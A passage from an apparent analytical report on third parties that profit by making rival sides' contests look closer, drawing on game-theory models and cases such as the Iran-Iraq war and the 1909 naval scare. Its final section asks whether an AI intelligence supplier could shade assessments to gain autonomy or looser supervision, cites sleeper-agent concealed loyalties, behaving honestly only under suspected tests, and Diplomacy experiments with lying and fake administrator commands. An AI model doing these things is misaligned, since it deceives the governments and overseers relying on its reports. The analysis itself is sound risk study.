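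The player that concedes may value the prize more than its rival does. An earlier version, *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005), explains why it concedes anyway. Only a player that values the prize enormously would carry out a threat to fight for a very long time. Suppose the two players' values follow exponential distributions, which have long upper tails, with averages of 100 and 90. The first player is about 3 times as likely as the second to have a value above 1,000, and about 260 times as likely to have one above 5,000. The longer the threatened fight, the more believable the first player's threat is compared with the second's.

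Uncertainty can make a player look strong because the upper tail of its possible values matters so much. If values follow normal distributions, the player with the wider spread counts as the stronger, even if its average is lower. To keep such a contest going, a third party would have to match the extremes of what each side believes about the other, not just the averages.

This looks like the best support so far for keeping rivals evenly matched, at least for a third party paid by the month. But it depends on how one chooses among equilibria, and without a deadline or a similar change to the rules, the game has infinitely many. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that if each player's value for the prize is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, either player may be the more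 aggressive, to any degree. It also shows that two common ways of selecting one equilibrium work only if there is an upper limit to how much a player could value the prize. One assumes a small chance that a player will never quit, and the other makes the winner's losses depend partly on how long it had planned to fight.

Myatt's 2005 version adds that a weaker player leaves quickly, but not instantly, when the change to the rules is more than negligible, and that players who look nearly equal do fight. So a third party may have some margin for error. Strength in Myatt's model also depends on how much each side wants to win, so a supplier that reported only on troops and guns would affect it indirectly at most.

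### What each side knows about its own stakes

A side may also be unsure how much winning would be worth to it. A disputed province, for instance, might turn out to be expensive to hold. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) asked whether a confrontation becomes safer when each side learns more about what winning would be worth to it.

In Sorokin and Winter's model, two sides escalate until one concedes, which counts as peace, or a disaster leaves both with nothing. The side that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus its own benefit from winning. When the two sides start in identical positions and their benefits are independent, better private knowledge of those benefits always makes peace more likely and leaves both sides better off on average. Sorokin and Winter give figures for the case where the benefits are equally likely to fall anywhere in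 a range.

| Range of possible benefits | Chance of peace if neither side knows its benefit | Chance of peace if each side knows its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

A side that learns it has little to gain concedes earlier, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The earlier concessions matter more, because one concession is enough to end the confrontation, so this information makes peace more likely. Raising the stakes makes peace less likely. In one comparison, the chance of peace falls from 87 to 81 percent when higher benefits become more likely and the average benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

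In this setting, a third party that profits from a long confrontation should leave both sides ignorant of how much they would benefit from winning. If both sides start out equally well informed, slightly improving one side's knowledge raises the chance of peace by half as much as the same improvement for both. But informing only one side can lower the chance of peace when one already knows more than the other. Suppose each side's benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. One side knows its benefit exactly, while the other has learned so little about its own that its best estimate is almost always close to 0.5. The less informed side concedes almost at once, and peace is nearly certain. This is close to Myatt's result, since the better-informed side might expect a benefit near 1 and the other almost certainly does not. If the less informed side is told its exact benefit, the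 chance of peace falls to 87 percent.

These results are consistent with Szydlowski's. His sender reveals which player is stronger, so good news for one player is always bad news for the other. In Sorokin and Winter's model, each side learns something unrelated to its opponent's benefit, and Sorokin and Winter make no claim about information that concerns both sides.

### Income from fighting and income from help

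Unlike a swing player, Szydlowski's sender earns more the longer the fight lasts and never joins either side, so it has no leverage. The rivals in the model also cannot negotiate a settlement, which is one of the main ways real rivals escape a third party that profits from their fight.

Prolonging the fight does not necessarily raise the price of help. In Szydlowski's model, contests are never close. The only doubt is about which player is stronger, and that doubt doesn't raise the price. In the previous section's example of a 4-unit lead that could belong to either rival, moving p from 0.9 to 0.8 might persuade the second rival to keep fighting, but the swing player's help would be worth 4.1 at both beliefs. The swing player can prolong the fight just by keeping each rival hoping that it is ahead, but to raise its price it has to convince them that the gap is small.

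A third party that can profit from both selling its help and the fighting itself may have to choose between them. Suppose its help would end the fight at once and it could sell that help for 46, the price at parity in the logistic contest. In the pipetting example, a fight that starts from even odds lasts 9.2 months on average. These figures come from different models, but as a rough guide, the third party should sell immediately if it earns less than about 60 a year from the fighting and wait if it earns more. A third party that is better at prolonging the fight has less reason to help either side win.

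In *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, Powell (2017) models a third party that can join a war and that makes a steady profit or loss as long as the fighting continues. It also cares who wins and, if it has taken sides, wants to be on the winning side. It influences the war by joining, whereas Szydlowski's sender does so by providing information. Powell finds a "boomerang" effect that tends to make the third party's choice of side unpredictable and coalitions unstable. Rivals would therefore find it hard to judge how much to pay to keep such a party from joining the enemy.

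Powell also warns that this makes the effects of intervention hard to measure. If third parties decide whether to join a war by looking at how it is going, the wars they enter will differ from the wars they stay out of before their help arrives. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would mistake those earlier differences for effects of the help.

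## Suppliers accused of distorting the balance, and what people pay when told a contest is close

So far the claim has rested on models and the story of one fifteenth-century constable. A modern case would have to show that the supplier knew roughly how the rivals stood, that it told at least one of them the contest was closer than that, that the rival believed it, and that the rival then paid the supplier more than it would have if told the truth.

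People who accuse a supplier of distortion usually point to its motive and to figures that turned out wrong. These don't prove distortion, because an honest supplier can also have a motive and be wrong. It is even harder to establish how much more a rival paid because of the distortion, since that requires knowing what it would have paid otherwise.

### Intelligence for both sides in the Iran–Iraq war

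In 1986 the United States was helping both sides in the Iran-Iraq war, which had begun in 1980. That December, Woodward (1986) reported in *CIA Aiding Iraq in Gulf War* that the Central Intelligence Agency had been giving Iraq satellite information for nearly two years to help it bomb Iran's oil terminals and power plants. Over the same period, the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. In August 1986 the agency opened a direct link to Baghdad, and its director, William Casey, met senior Iraqi officials twice that autumn to check that the link was working. One American official described the policy as "a cynical attempt to engineer a stalemate".

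The administration denied this the same day. Johnson (1986), in *Source says U.S. sends data to Iraq*, quoted a senior official who confirmed that Iraq was getting intelligence but said it consisted of bomb-damage assessments, not satellite photographs. Another official said the aim was a quick end to the war with no winners or losers, and that "our idea wasn't to prolong the war".

None of this involved false information. In January 1987, however, the New York Times reported that the United States had given Iran and Iraq deliberately distorted intelligence so that neither would win. Woodward and Morgan (1987) reported the replies in *Soviet Threat Toward Iran Overstated, Casey Concluded*. A CIA spokesman called the article false and said it would be "stupid" to mislead either side. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said that as far as he knew Iraq's information had been "dead on the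 mark". But a congressional source described one exception to the generally accurate intelligence that Iran received, when the Americans had made Iraqi forces look stronger than they were so that Iran would not attack.

If the source was right, somebody in Washington knew the real balance and misreported it. But the source was anonymous, and the story includes no date, no figures and no sign that Iran believed the report or called off an attack.

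It is also unclear whether the report made the war look closer, because that depends on which side was ahead, and the answer varied by measure. Woodward cites intelligence estimates that Iraq had at least four times as much major equipment as Iran and about four times as many regular troops. But Iran had roughly three times the population and sent waves of young irregulars into battle. Stephen Goose, a defence researcher whom Johnson interviewed, said that analysts thought the war had tilted slightly towards Iran. Exaggerating Iraq's strength made the two sides look more even if those analysts were right, but it overstated Iraq's lead if tanks and aircraft mattered most.

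Stars and Stripes' *Iraq says U.S. gave misleading data* (1987) relays an interview in which Iraq's deputy prime minister, Taha Yassin Ramadan, accused the United States of intentionally misleading Iraq about Iranian plans and so causing the deaths of Iraqi soldiers. He said Iraq first became suspicious in February 1986, when Iran attacked Fao after the Americans had insisted it would attack a central point on the border.

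A wrong forecast is weak evidence of a lie, since Iran presumably wanted its enemies to expect the attack somewhere else. This forecast was also about where the attack would come, not how strong either army was. And Ramadan said it was clear that the Americans wanted Iraq to lose, so he did not think they were after a stalemate.

Iraq did have grounds for complaint, though of a different kind. Boren and Cohen (1987), in *Letter to Daniel K. Inouye*, passed on the findings of the Senate Intelligence Committee's preliminary inquiry. In January 1986 American officials promised Iran intelligence on Iraqi positions as a sign of good faith. They handed over one sample late that month and another in mid-February, the month of the Fao attack. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had objected that the material could give Iran an advantage in the war, but the national security adviser, John Poindexter,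 insisted. McMahon's objection suggests that the Americans harmed Iraq by giving Iran accurate intelligence, because false information would hardly have helped Iran. But the inquiry took evidence for only 18 days, and several central figures, including Poindexter, declined to testify.

### Wanting a stalemate and wanting a higher price

Even if the New York Times was right that the United States distorted its intelligence so that neither side would win, that would not make the United States a swing player seeking a higher price.

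A government that wants a stalemate has reason to frighten whichever side is about to win and to give the other side honest help. It may do both for free, because the stalemate is what it wants. A seller seeking a higher price wants the rivals to think its help could decide the war, and it gains only if one of them then pays more.

The United States seems more to have been pursuing a stalemate. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official during the war, later testified that the United States shared the intelligence with Iraq to keep it from losing, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). When Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, led a secret mission to Tehran in May 1986, his instructions were that the United States wanted neither an Iraqi victory nor an overwhelming Iranian one. The Americans offered Iran the intelligence to win its trust, not as something to sell. Most of this resembles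 the policy of Tissaphernes, who changed the real balance between Athens and Sparta by deciding how much help to give.

The weapons sold at a large markup. According to Boren and Cohen, the Pentagon charged $4.4 million, transport included, for a set of spare parts for HAWK anti-aircraft missiles. At a meeting in Europe that May, the price under discussion for Iran was about $22.5 million. Several things besides leverage could explain this fivefold markup. The United States was publicly urging other governments not to arm Iran, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) noted, so Iran could not shop around freely. The financier who advanced $15 million for the deal received post-dated cheques for $18 million, or 20 percent interest for one month. The Iranian middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, reportedly said the price was high because the money was supporting the contras, the rebels in Nicaragua. Boren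 and Cohen do not link the markup to any false picture of Iraq's strength.

The Iranians soon caught the overcharging because they had a price list for HAWK parts. By July the discrepancies were too large to explain away, and Iran agreed to pay $4 million for the parts that had come on McFarlane's plane. No such list exists for an enemy's strength, so it is probably harder for a buyer to catch a supplier that distorts the balance.

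Washington mainly wanted Iran to get the hostages released. Exaggerating Iraq's strength could in principle have made Iran more anxious for missiles and readier to press for the hostages' release in return. But the congressional source said the exaggeration was meant to stop an attack, and an Iran that stayed on the defensive might well have needed fewer weapons.

The Americans may have come closer to selling through fear when they talked about the Soviet Union. In March 1986 Gates asked CIA analysts for material on the Soviet military threat to Iran, for McFarlane to use in briefing the Iranians. That spring, according to Woodward and Morgan, Casey issued a revised estimate concluding that the Soviets were less likely to attack Iran than the agency had thought in 1985. McFarlane's instructions for Tehran still stressed a common interest in resisting the Soviet threat. Perhaps his delegation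 knowingly overstated the danger, or had not taken in the new estimate. Either way, the warning achieved little. After a meeting in February, Oliver North of the National Security Council staff had written that the Iranians shared the American view of the Soviet threat but greatly distrusted the United States. The talks in Tehran ended without an agreement.

### The British naval scare of 1909

Arms makers have a simpler motive for exaggerating the strength of a customer's rival, because frightened customers buy more weapons. The best-known accusation is against Herbert Mulliner, managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works, over the British panic of 1909 about German battleships.

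Britain's policy was to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned that Germany had ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. If Germany also finished them early, Britain's lead might disappear by the spring of 1912. According to the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, by then.

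| Forecast or result for spring 1912 | German dreadnoughts | British lead, with 18 ships |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption before the scare | 13 | 5 |
| What the Admiralty came to expect | 17 | 1 |
| The Admiralty's worst case | 21 | −3 |
| Actual number | 10 | 8 |

The Conservative politician Arthur Balfour went further, insisting that Germany would have 25. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by campaigners against the arms trade, gives that figure and puts the actual German total at nine. Whether the total was nine or ten hardly matters, since both are below even the less alarming forecast of 13.

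Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts under its 1908 estimates. The 1909 estimates provided for four at once and four more if the fears proved justified, and in July Parliament voted for the second four as well. Britain had thought it was five ships ahead, now thought it might be one ahead or three behind, and bought four times as many ships as the year before. This is good evidence that a rival will pay heavily for strength when its lead seems to be vanishing, but it does not show whether Britain paid because the race looked close or because it feared losing.

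Mulliner had a motive. Three shipbuilding companies owned his firm, and Grace's Guide records that the firm had invested heavily in equipment for making naval guns. According to Arming All Sides, the new plant stood idle while orders went to two larger firms, Vickers and Armstrong. In May 1906 Mulliner wrote to the government to warn that Krupp, the German arms maker, was expanding its works so that it could produce large naval guns quickly. In the letter, which Press Association's *Armoury of the World* later quoted, he predicted a possible output "far in excess of the whole capacity of Britain".

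Mulliner continued his warnings for three years, and on 3 March 1909 the prime minister received him at Downing Street. Ten days later the government published naval estimates that were £2.8 million higher. That December, Dominion's *The Race for Ships* (1909) reported Mulliner's claim that his interviews with ministers had led them to accept his conclusions. Arming All Sides accepts that he had this influence.

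Seligmann disputes this. The Admiralty knew that Mulliner stood to gain, and the officer who handled his 1906 letter noted that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source" was desirable. The navy had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905, and its attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, saw the new workshops himself. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, noted that he was only confirming existing reports. The panic started with the news that Germany had placed orders early. That news came from Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, who confirmed a Berlin newspaper's story in October 1908.

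The dates support Seligmann. On 15 January 1909, weeks before Mulliner visited Downing Street, the admirals on the Admiralty's board signed a statement that the German acceleration was real. Mulliner may still have helped to win over the Cabinet, where David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill opposed the larger programme.

### The informant whom the Admiralty trusted

The Admiralty did trust at least one informant with something to sell. To check Heath's reports, it turned to Trevor Dawson, a director of Vickers, which could expect to gain at least as much from a naval scare as Mulliner's firm. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons in April 1909 that Vickers was one of only two firms from which the navy had so far bought mountings for 12-inch guns (Hansard, 1909). Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he was a former naval officer.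 His service is some evidence of his character, but his firm still had an interest in a scare.

In February 1909 Dawson visited a shipyard in Hamburg and found that it had started no unexpected warships but was collecting material for one. A yard in Danzig refused him entry, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship before the contract was due. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of the year. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a full year.

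Dawson seems to have reported honestly, since a pure scaremonger would hardly have volunteered that Hamburg had started no extra ships. The central claim was also true. At the end of March, Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted that the office had promised contracts for two ships to the Hamburg and Danzig yards months early. He said that it had done so to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date.

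The Admiralty wrongly assumed that because Germany had begun the ships early, it would finish them early. Slade thought that German yards could complete such ships in little more than two years, but they needed between 36 and 40 months. The German navy kept changing its designs and holding up inspections, and the armour, which came from a near-monopoly, was usually late. British visitors had seen the excellent workshops but missed the delays, so their mostly true observations led to a forecast of 17 or even 21 ships. The actual number was ten.

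Visitors could see the workshops, so they came across the alarming facts without anyone selecting them. A supplier that wanted to mislead could get the same result by describing the workshops truthfully and leaving out the late armour.

Critics also suspected the Admiralty, which wanted more ships. Lloyd George dismissed its evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some later historians have suggested that it exploited the panic to get a larger budget. Seligmann makes a good case that it was sincere. McKenna had taken office as an advocate of spending cuts and risked his career by changing his mind. An admiral gave the same forecasts, 17 and possibly 21, in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to deceive. The navy's internal handbook still recorded the early contracts as fact in January 1913, long after the panic had passed. The Admiralty therefore does not meet the first condition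 for a real case, because it did not know the true balance.

Mulliner's firm had trouble getting any reward. In April, McKenna said that the navy's two existing suppliers could meet that year's demand for mountings. On 26 July, the day the Commons voted for the extra ships, he named Coventry as a third capable firm but could not say whether it had received an order (Hansard, 1909). According to Arming All Sides, the government did not want to be seen rewarding a firm whose managing director had lobbied so openly. Mulliner resigned with a generous payoff, a rear admiral replaced him, and large orders soon followed.

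The episode also differs from the swing player's case in who gets the money. One firm's warning raises demand for every firm's guns, so Mulliner's warning helped Vickers and Armstrong as well as himself, whereas a swing player is the only seller of its own help. A swing player can also threaten to join the enemy, but nothing suggests that Britain bought guns from Coventry, or from anybody else, to keep those guns from going to Germany.

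### Emails about a race that is barely lost

Political fundraising allows a cleaner test, because a campaign can send different messages to different people and count the money. In *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence*, Rogers and Moore (2014) reported three survey experiments, a study of past campaign emails, and two field experiments that used fundraising emails and had more than a million observations. Emails emphasising polls in which the candidate was barely losing raised 55 percent more than those emphasising polls in which he was barely winning.

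Harvard's Kennedy School later removed the paper from its working paper series at the authors' request, and the notice gives no reason. Authors withdraw working papers for many reasons, so this does not show that the result was wrong. The surviving abstract gives neither dollar amounts nor a margin of error, and readers can't rely much on the 55 percent figure without both.

Even if the figure is right, it does not measure the effect of closeness, because both emails described a close race and differed in which candidate was slightly behind. To isolate closeness, a campaign would have to vary the size of the gap as well, for example by sending four emails that put its candidate 1 point ahead, 1 point behind, 15 points ahead and 15 points behind. If closeness raises donations, each 1-point email should bring in more than the 15-point email on the same side.

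The leverage formula does not predict the 55 percent difference either. In the logistic contest, the curve is equally steep just above and just below parity, so a small donation changes the candidate's chances by the same amount whether he is 1 point ahead or 1 point behind. If donors really give that much more when their candidate is behind, they are responding to something other than the effect of their money on the result. Perhaps a narrow lead makes them complacent, or the prospect of losing upsets them more than that of winning pleases them.

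Rogers and Moore found that uncommitted voters preferred a candidate who was barely winning, while committed supporters were more motivated when their candidate was barely losing. A public poll showing one candidate just behind should therefore motivate that candidate's supporters and relax the other's. Somebody who wanted to alarm both camps would have to show them different polls.

Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaigns seem to have done something like this. Both were more likely to email supporters that they were barely losing than that they were barely winning. The candidates could not both be behind in the same poll, but each campaign could stay truthful by choosing which polls to mention and when. The campaigns presumably thought such emails worked, which supports the experiments a little, but the email finding comes from the same withdrawn paper.

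The roles also differ from those in the swing player's case, because here one of the rivals reports the balance and its own supporters pay. Those supporters are more like the British taxpayers of 1909, who paid for their own side's ships, than like a duke bidding for Saint-Quentin.

### Which links have evidence

Of the four links in the chain, the best supported here is that rivals who think their lead has shrunk will pay more for strength. Nearly all of that support comes from Britain in 1909, when the money went to British shipbuilders and gunmakers. This spending is evidence of demand for strength in general, but little evidence of what Britain would have paid a third party that might otherwise have joined Germany. It also doesn't show whether help is really worth more in a close contest, because Britain's actual lead was comfortable throughout.

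The scare also shows that reports can make a contest look much closer than it is, even to professionals who distrust interested informants. But those reports were mostly true, and the people who drew the wrong conclusion from them believed it. The only evidence of deliberate distortion is an anonymous account of a single report to Iran, which had no known effect.

No supplier in these cases knowingly exaggerated how close a contest was and then collected a higher price for its help. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because the customers of a supplier that did so successfully would still think it had told them the truth, so the case would not be on record as a deception.

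A customer with no satellites of its own may have to stay with a supplier it distrusts. By Ramadan's account, Iraq began to doubt American intelligence in February 1986, yet it accepted the direct link to Washington that August. When the arms sales to Iran came to light in November, Iraq's ambassador asked to see Casey, who offered no apology but promised to keep the satellite information coming.

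The naval scare did more lasting damage to trust. In 1912 Churchill, who by then ran the navy, proposed that Britain and Germany both stop building warships for a year. According to Arming All Sides, Tirpitz dismissed the offer as another dishonest British manoeuvre, "like the Mulliner scare".

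## Whether an AI that supplies intelligence could do this

Governments have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for intelligence work. A model that estimates how two rivals compare could shade its estimates, for its own benefit or for somebody else's. The argument that it could gain leverage in this way has four premises:

1. Rivals rely on an AI to estimate how strong they are relative to each other.
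2. The AI, or somebody behind it, gains if the rivals go on needing it.
3. The AI can make a contest look closer than it is and still be believed.
4. Rivals who think the contest is close give the AI more, such as access, computing power, autonomy or looser supervision.

No reported case shows an AI inflating closeness to gain leverage. The evidence that exists bears on the premises one at a time.

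### What governments ask models to do

The best-known military example is the American campaign against Iran in 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Simulating a battle comes close to estimating the balance between the two sides, because it requires assumptions about how strong each side is. But Defense One (2026) cautions against overstating Claude's role, since Claude is one part of a larger military system called Maven.

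The CIA recently used AI to produce its first fully autonomous intelligence report, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Over the next few years, AI assistants are to help the agency's analysts draft assessments, check findings and spot trends. Deputy director Michael Ellis stressed that humans will still make the important decisions. That protects them only if they have time to think, and in the Iran war people had less and less time to review targeting decisions that came from AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

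CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an adversary linked to Iran also tried to use Claude to target American naval forces. The story draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the company says it disrupted every operation it describes. So both sides of a conflict used one company's models, although one side did so against the company's wishes.

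None of these governments is known to have asked an AI which side was stronger overall. They may start to as AI makes up more of their strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure, which makes a war between AIs and humans more likely. The same problem would affect two human rivals that both depend on AI. A naval attaché in 1909 could at least look at the shipyards, but a government that wanted to know how good its rival's models were might have to ask a model to assess systems much like itself.

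Leaders may also stop checking the AI's assessments. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand their judgment over to a model when problems are tiring and uncertain. He also ran strategy scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. He calls these results anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios.

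### Who gains if the rivals need the model

A company that sells AI models to an army has an interest in being needed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Mulliner had the same motive in 1909 and the same weakness, because a scare also helps a supplier's competitors. An American company also cannot easily threaten to work for America's enemies.

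Training could produce the same bias without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If analysts rated reports of a close contest higher than reports that nothing had changed, training on those ratings would favour reports of a close contest. This is a conjecture for intelligence reports, but it assumes less about the model than the other explanations do, because the model needs no plan and no interest in the result.

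A model might also have aims of its own. Goldstein repeats a common argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, autonomy and resources, so a model with lasting goals would have a reason to stay needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that an insider or a foreign government could build a secret loyalty into a model. It cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations show that people can give a model a concealed aim, but not that a model has developed one by itself and used it to set two customers against each other.

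If the bias is a habit learned from ratings, it should appear in tests as well as in real work, because the model has no reason to suspend it. But if the model slants its reports on purpose, it could report accurately whenever it suspects a test.

### How well models mislead

Researchers have tested how persuasive language models are in Diplomacy, a board game in which up to seven powers compete for control of Europe before the First World War. Players can negotiate in private, then all submit their orders at once. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets language models play the full game without special training.

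In their persuasion experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to improve its relations and was told to use one of six methods. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped classing Turkey as an enemy. The researchers ran 20 games for each method and repeated the experiment with three models playing Turkey. Mistral-Small, a fairly small model, played all the other powers.

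Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, whose success rates were indistinguishable from zero. The sixth method, a fake administrator's command ordering the other player to obey, succeeded about as often as the best of the other five and changed relations more than twice as much. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved little without the fake command.

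These models lied because they were instructed to, and the model they fooled, Mistral-Small, was a weak one. The game also gives players little chance to lie about strength, which is the kind of lie that matters here, because everyone can see every army and fleet on the board. Players can still deceive each other about their intentions. An intelligence agency is harder to fool than Mistral-Small, but it can't see all of every country's forces as a player can in the game.

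Other powers usually grew less friendly towards a player as its forces grew, but OpenAI's o3 built a large army and stayed on good terms with its neighbours. That ability would help a leader avoid an alliance against it. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relations also made o3 reluctant to attack its friends. With negotiation switched off, o3 beat the model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. When they could talk, the difference was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

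Earlier work also suggests that talk may matter less than it seems. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a separate planning system. A later analysis, which Duffy and colleagues cite, found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy rather than its messages.

Working out how much to exaggerate is a separate skill. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several models standard problems in Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the earlier example of the prosecutor and the judge. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 solved them reliably. These problems supply the probabilities and payoffs, which a model advising a government would have to estimate. But more capable models have appeared since, so these results are better read as a minimum for what AI can now do on such problems.

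Lin and colleagues also point out that a receiver that knows what the sender wants can bargain by threatening to ignore all reports unless the sender adopts a more honest rule. In the earlier example with a fixed fee of 30, the swing player's best rule earned it 19.5 on average and left the rival with nothing. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard one, picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Here that agreement is full truth-telling, which gives the swing player 12 and the rival 6.5. A model that has to deal with the same customer for years may therefore have less room to distort its reports than one that reports once.

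### What a close race does to caution

The fourth premise has the most theory behind it, because economists and philosophers have modelled races to build a powerful and dangerous technology. The starting point is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
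- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will overtake if s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which is the same as s being larger than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

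safety = Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 runs a 40 percent risk of disaster, and one that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk. If the real lead is 0.6 and an AI persuades the leader that its lead is only 0.2, the leader still wins but takes twice the risk it needed to. The AI does not have to deceive the second team.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. By their formulas, for two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. But with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risks are zero, 56 and 42 percent, so the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than only their own.

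### Less caution does not always mean a higher price

A leader that cuts its precautions has not necessarily given the AI anything. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, enmity is 1, and a swing player can add 0.1 to the capability of either team. Applying the leverage formula to this race gives:

| Leader's known lead | Most the leader would pay | Most the second team would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
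| 0.05 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 |

The leader would pay twice as much for help when it is well ahead as when the teams are level, because the winner of a close race has given up most of its safety to win, which makes winning worth little. The second team offers less as the lead grows. In open bidding, the leader has to pay only slightly more than the second team offers, so the price is 10 when the teams are level and almost nothing at a lead of 0.3. A swing player that sells by auction therefore still prefers a close race, though one that could charge the leader the most it would pay would prefer a wide lead.

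With less enmity, the second team may prefer that the leader get the help. At an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, helping the leader raises its safety to 0.8, and the second team gets half the benefit of a fairly safe success, worth 40. If the second team gets the help instead, the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety drops to 0.4, and the second team gets only 20.

Only some senders would benefit from reduced caution itself. If the precautions are testing and supervising AI, a model whose goal is autonomy benefits when the leader skips them. The benefit to a vendor is less clear, because the disaster would harm it too.

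### Learning that a rival is close, or far away

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by using the logistic curve from the earlier leverage examples. Its term for the curve's steepness, k in those examples, is decisiveness.

When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they find they are far apart, and cut corners to win if they find they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where losing the race is nearly as bad as a disaster, public knowledge is more dangerous if decisiveness is above about 6 and safer if it is below that. When decisiveness is low, luck decides most of the race, so neither state will give up much safety, whatever it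 knows.

An AI that wanted both sides to take more risks would therefore gain more from falsely reporting that they are close when small leads decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to treat small leads as decisive when they think success is near and know how to reach it. American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing major findings on nuclear fission in 1942. But once the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take to build, it spent heavily on speed and put relatively less effort into safety.

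Their Cold War cases show how beliefs about a rival can change spending. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own programme a low priority, but it launched a satellite within four months. In the same period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles. The United States had built 40 by then, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand.

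The missile race is awkward for the claim about closeness, because the Americans still raced when Soviet boasts had made them think they were well behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the real figures were secret and the Soviet Union never proved the lead it claimed, so the United States did not conclude that racing was hopeless. That seems reasonable, but it means that a report of a wide gap may calm or alarm a rival, depending on how well the sender can prove the gap.

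In both cases the extra money went to American rockets, not to whoever had described the Soviet threat. An AI that described such a threat would gain from the spending only if it were also what the rivals buy. That is more plausible for AI than it was for a constable or a spy, because a government that fears losing an AI race will probably spend on computing power and give its models more of the research to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

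### Whether fear of disaster holds the rivals back

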